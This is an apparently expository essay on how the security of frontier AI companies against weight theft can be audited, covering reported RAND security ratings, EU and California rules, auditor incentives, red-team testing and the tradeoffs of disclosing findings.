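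Private companies more often rely on certificates. Shops and payment firms that handle bank cards must meet a security standard set by the card industry, and large ones hire an approved assessor to check them every year. Heartland Payment Systems passed this check in April 2008, then announced in January 2009 that thieves had been collecting card numbers from its network. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and by mid-December thieves had taken about 40 million of its customers' card numbers.

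After the Heartland theft, a senior executive at Visa said that no company had yet been found to comply with the standard at the time of its breach. That may be true, because compliance can lapse the day after the assessor leaves, and investigators look much harder after a theft than the assessor did before it. But if every breach is taken as proof that the company was not compliant, no breach can count against the standard. Finding out afterward that the certificate was wrong also did not help the customers who had relied on it.

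Certification may have prevented thefts at many other companies, so these cases don't show that it is useless. Finding out whether it did would require comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones, which is difficult because large card processors have little choice about certification.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels, and remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not verify them (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, The Jerusalem Post).

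Anthropic objected to the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

The objection is a good reason to distrust the exact level. Outside assessors may overlook safeguards that a company keeps secret. They may also overlook weaknesses, as everyone outside Anthropic did with the filters, so the rating could as easily be too generous as too harsh. A company that thinks its rating is too harsh can give the assessors access to its internal security.

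The broader finding does not depend much on RAND's access. In August Anthropic had already admitted that its protections were not designed to stop the most capable state attacks or sophisticated insiders. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic may fall somewhat short of it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

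The ratings also became more definite as other publications repeated them. A subheading in Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies "below the required" level, while the article itself puts them at or below it. RAND's levels are a researchers' scale, and the law does not require companies to reach any of them. The ratings reached the public through two unnamed people and several retellings, without the date of the assessment or a list of what the assessors examined, so they are much less informative than a single number suggests.

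### What companies now have to do

European, Californian and US federal officials have each asked AI companies to describe their security, but they ask for different information and share the answers with different people.

| Arrangement | What it asks for | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A security goal that names the attackers a company means to stop, measures to meet it, and reports of serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public in some cases |
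| California's SB 53 | A published description of how the company secures unreleased weights, and reports of certain incidents | The public sees the description, with redactions; a state emergency office receives the incident reports |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Not yet clear |

The voluntary EU code of July 2025 offers companies a way to show that they meet the AI Act's security duties for the most capable models. Companies choose their own security goal, but it has to cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect. The code also expects companies to test their defences, through methods such as outside reviews and hired attackers.

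Companies that follow the code have to write a safety and security framework. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has published a template for one, with example wording and sections on security measures and how well they work. A template saves effort and makes companies easier to compare. It also makes a good document easier to produce without good security, so a regulator has to check the systems as well as the text.

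SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish such a framework. They must say how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. They may leave out details to protect trade secrets or security if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

Under the EU code, a company should report a theft of weights within five days of finding out, but under California's SB 53 the theft is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If spies copied a model and used it quietly for two years, the company might never have to tell California under that rule.

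The White House accord, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against. That matters less if they spend the first month finding out what controls each company has. It would be worse if a company chose its auditor, agreed the scope and published a favourable result before the standards came out.

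Companies have also made their own promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. It also urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from an earlier commitment to pause development. A company could retreat from a promise of audits in the same way.

### How to make audits better

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called on AI developers in December to give independent evaluators access to their internal systems. He was mainly concerned with self-improving AI, but the same access would let an auditor examine how a company protects its weights. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) includes a model's security in what a third party might assess.

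Giving auditors inside access would answer Anthropic's objection to the RAND ratings, and the inspector general's report on the NSA shows how much such access can uncover. But it also makes the auditors insiders, and a spy might find it easier to join an auditing firm than an AI company. For most purposes, however, auditors need to see only settings, logs and the list of people with access, which they can read on the company's premises without a key to the weights.

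Who pays the auditor may matter as much as what the auditor can see. The best evidence comes from pollution audits rather than security audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution.

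AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the auditor. This may work less well for security than for chimney smoke, because anyone can measure smoke again, but two honest experts may disagree about how secure a company is. Few people have the right skills, and some of them probably hope to work for the companies they audit.

Hired attackers are less exposed to this problem, since a break-in is hard to dispute. If the same team attacked every company with the same budget and time, customers could compare how long each company held out. The auditor should also report what the attackers were not allowed to do, because a company can make itself look strong by ruling out the attacks it fears most.

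Auditors can test alarms the way Herley recommends, which is far more informative than a company's statement that it has an alarm. A company might claim that its staff will notice within a day if anyone moves more than 100 gigabytes out of the network that holds the weights. The auditor could then try it at unannounced times, using harmless files of random numbers. If the staff missed one transfer, the claim would be false. Even if they caught 20 out of 20, their real miss rate could be as high as 14%, since staff who miss 14% of transfers would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20 (0.86²⁰).

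Incident reporting costs less and can reveal problems that no auditor thought to look for, but it works only if companies notice incidents. A legal duty to report makes disclosure less damaging, because competitors have to report as well, but it doesn't make companies search for incidents. Regulators could ask each company how it searched and how far back its logs go, since Microsoft's did not go back far enough to show when its break-in began.

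Published levels would be the easiest result for outsiders to use. RAND has outlined several ways to run such a scheme, including a government programme that authorises developers to supply federal agencies and an industry consortium that certifies its members. The government programme would give companies a strong incentive to pass, because those that failed would lose customers. A consortium could start sooner and would probably know more about the technology, but its members would set their own standard.

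Either kind of certificate should state whether the company has the listed measures or has withstood the attackers that the level describes. For SL4 and above, an honest certificate could state at most that the company has the recommended measures, that named tests did not defeat them, and that nobody knows whether a leading state could defeat them.

Better security would also burden companies more than better auditing. Rosen thinks companies need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict employees' access, which could slow their work. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". An audit gives a company some reason to accept the delay if customers or regulators act on the result.

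### Would publishing weaknesses help thieves?

Companies reasonably object to publishing what auditors find, because a burglar could use a report that identifies a data centre with an unguarded door. Anthropic has withheld the caveats on several of its own controls, and the government released only a redacted version of the inspector general's report on the NSA.

The objection that disclosure helps attackers is strongest for details of unfixed problems and much weaker for other information about an audit. Customers and legislators learn a good deal from its date, the systems it covered, how long the hired attackers had, and the number of serious problems the company has left open for more than three months, while a thief learns almost nothing. Companies can publish the details of a problem once they have fixed it, as software makers commonly do. Some problems take years to fix, and until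 then outsiders may have to settle for knowing that they exist.

Publishing a rating such as SL3 may help thieves choose which company to attack. But a state with a large hacking service can test companies' defences for itself. People who cannot run such tests, including most customers and legislators, depend most on published ratings.

One common compromise is to give the full findings to a regulator and a summary to the public. This creates another risk, because the regulator then holds a list of every company's weaknesses. On the same day as the *Financial Times* report, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool to enter sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. A regulator might reduce the risk by sending inspectors to read the findings at each company and keeping as little as possible in its own files.

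Keeping findings too secret can also defeat the purpose of a review. The Polish papers of 1939 went to an army captain, Kempe, who was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, the head of codebreaking at the armed forces' cipher bureau. Fenner had helped develop Enigma's plugboard, so he was well placed to ask how the Poles had got past it. Kempe told him the papers made it clear that the Poles had broken Enigma, but never let him see them. Meyer records that after the war Fenner was still unwilling to state as a fact that the Poles had broken it.
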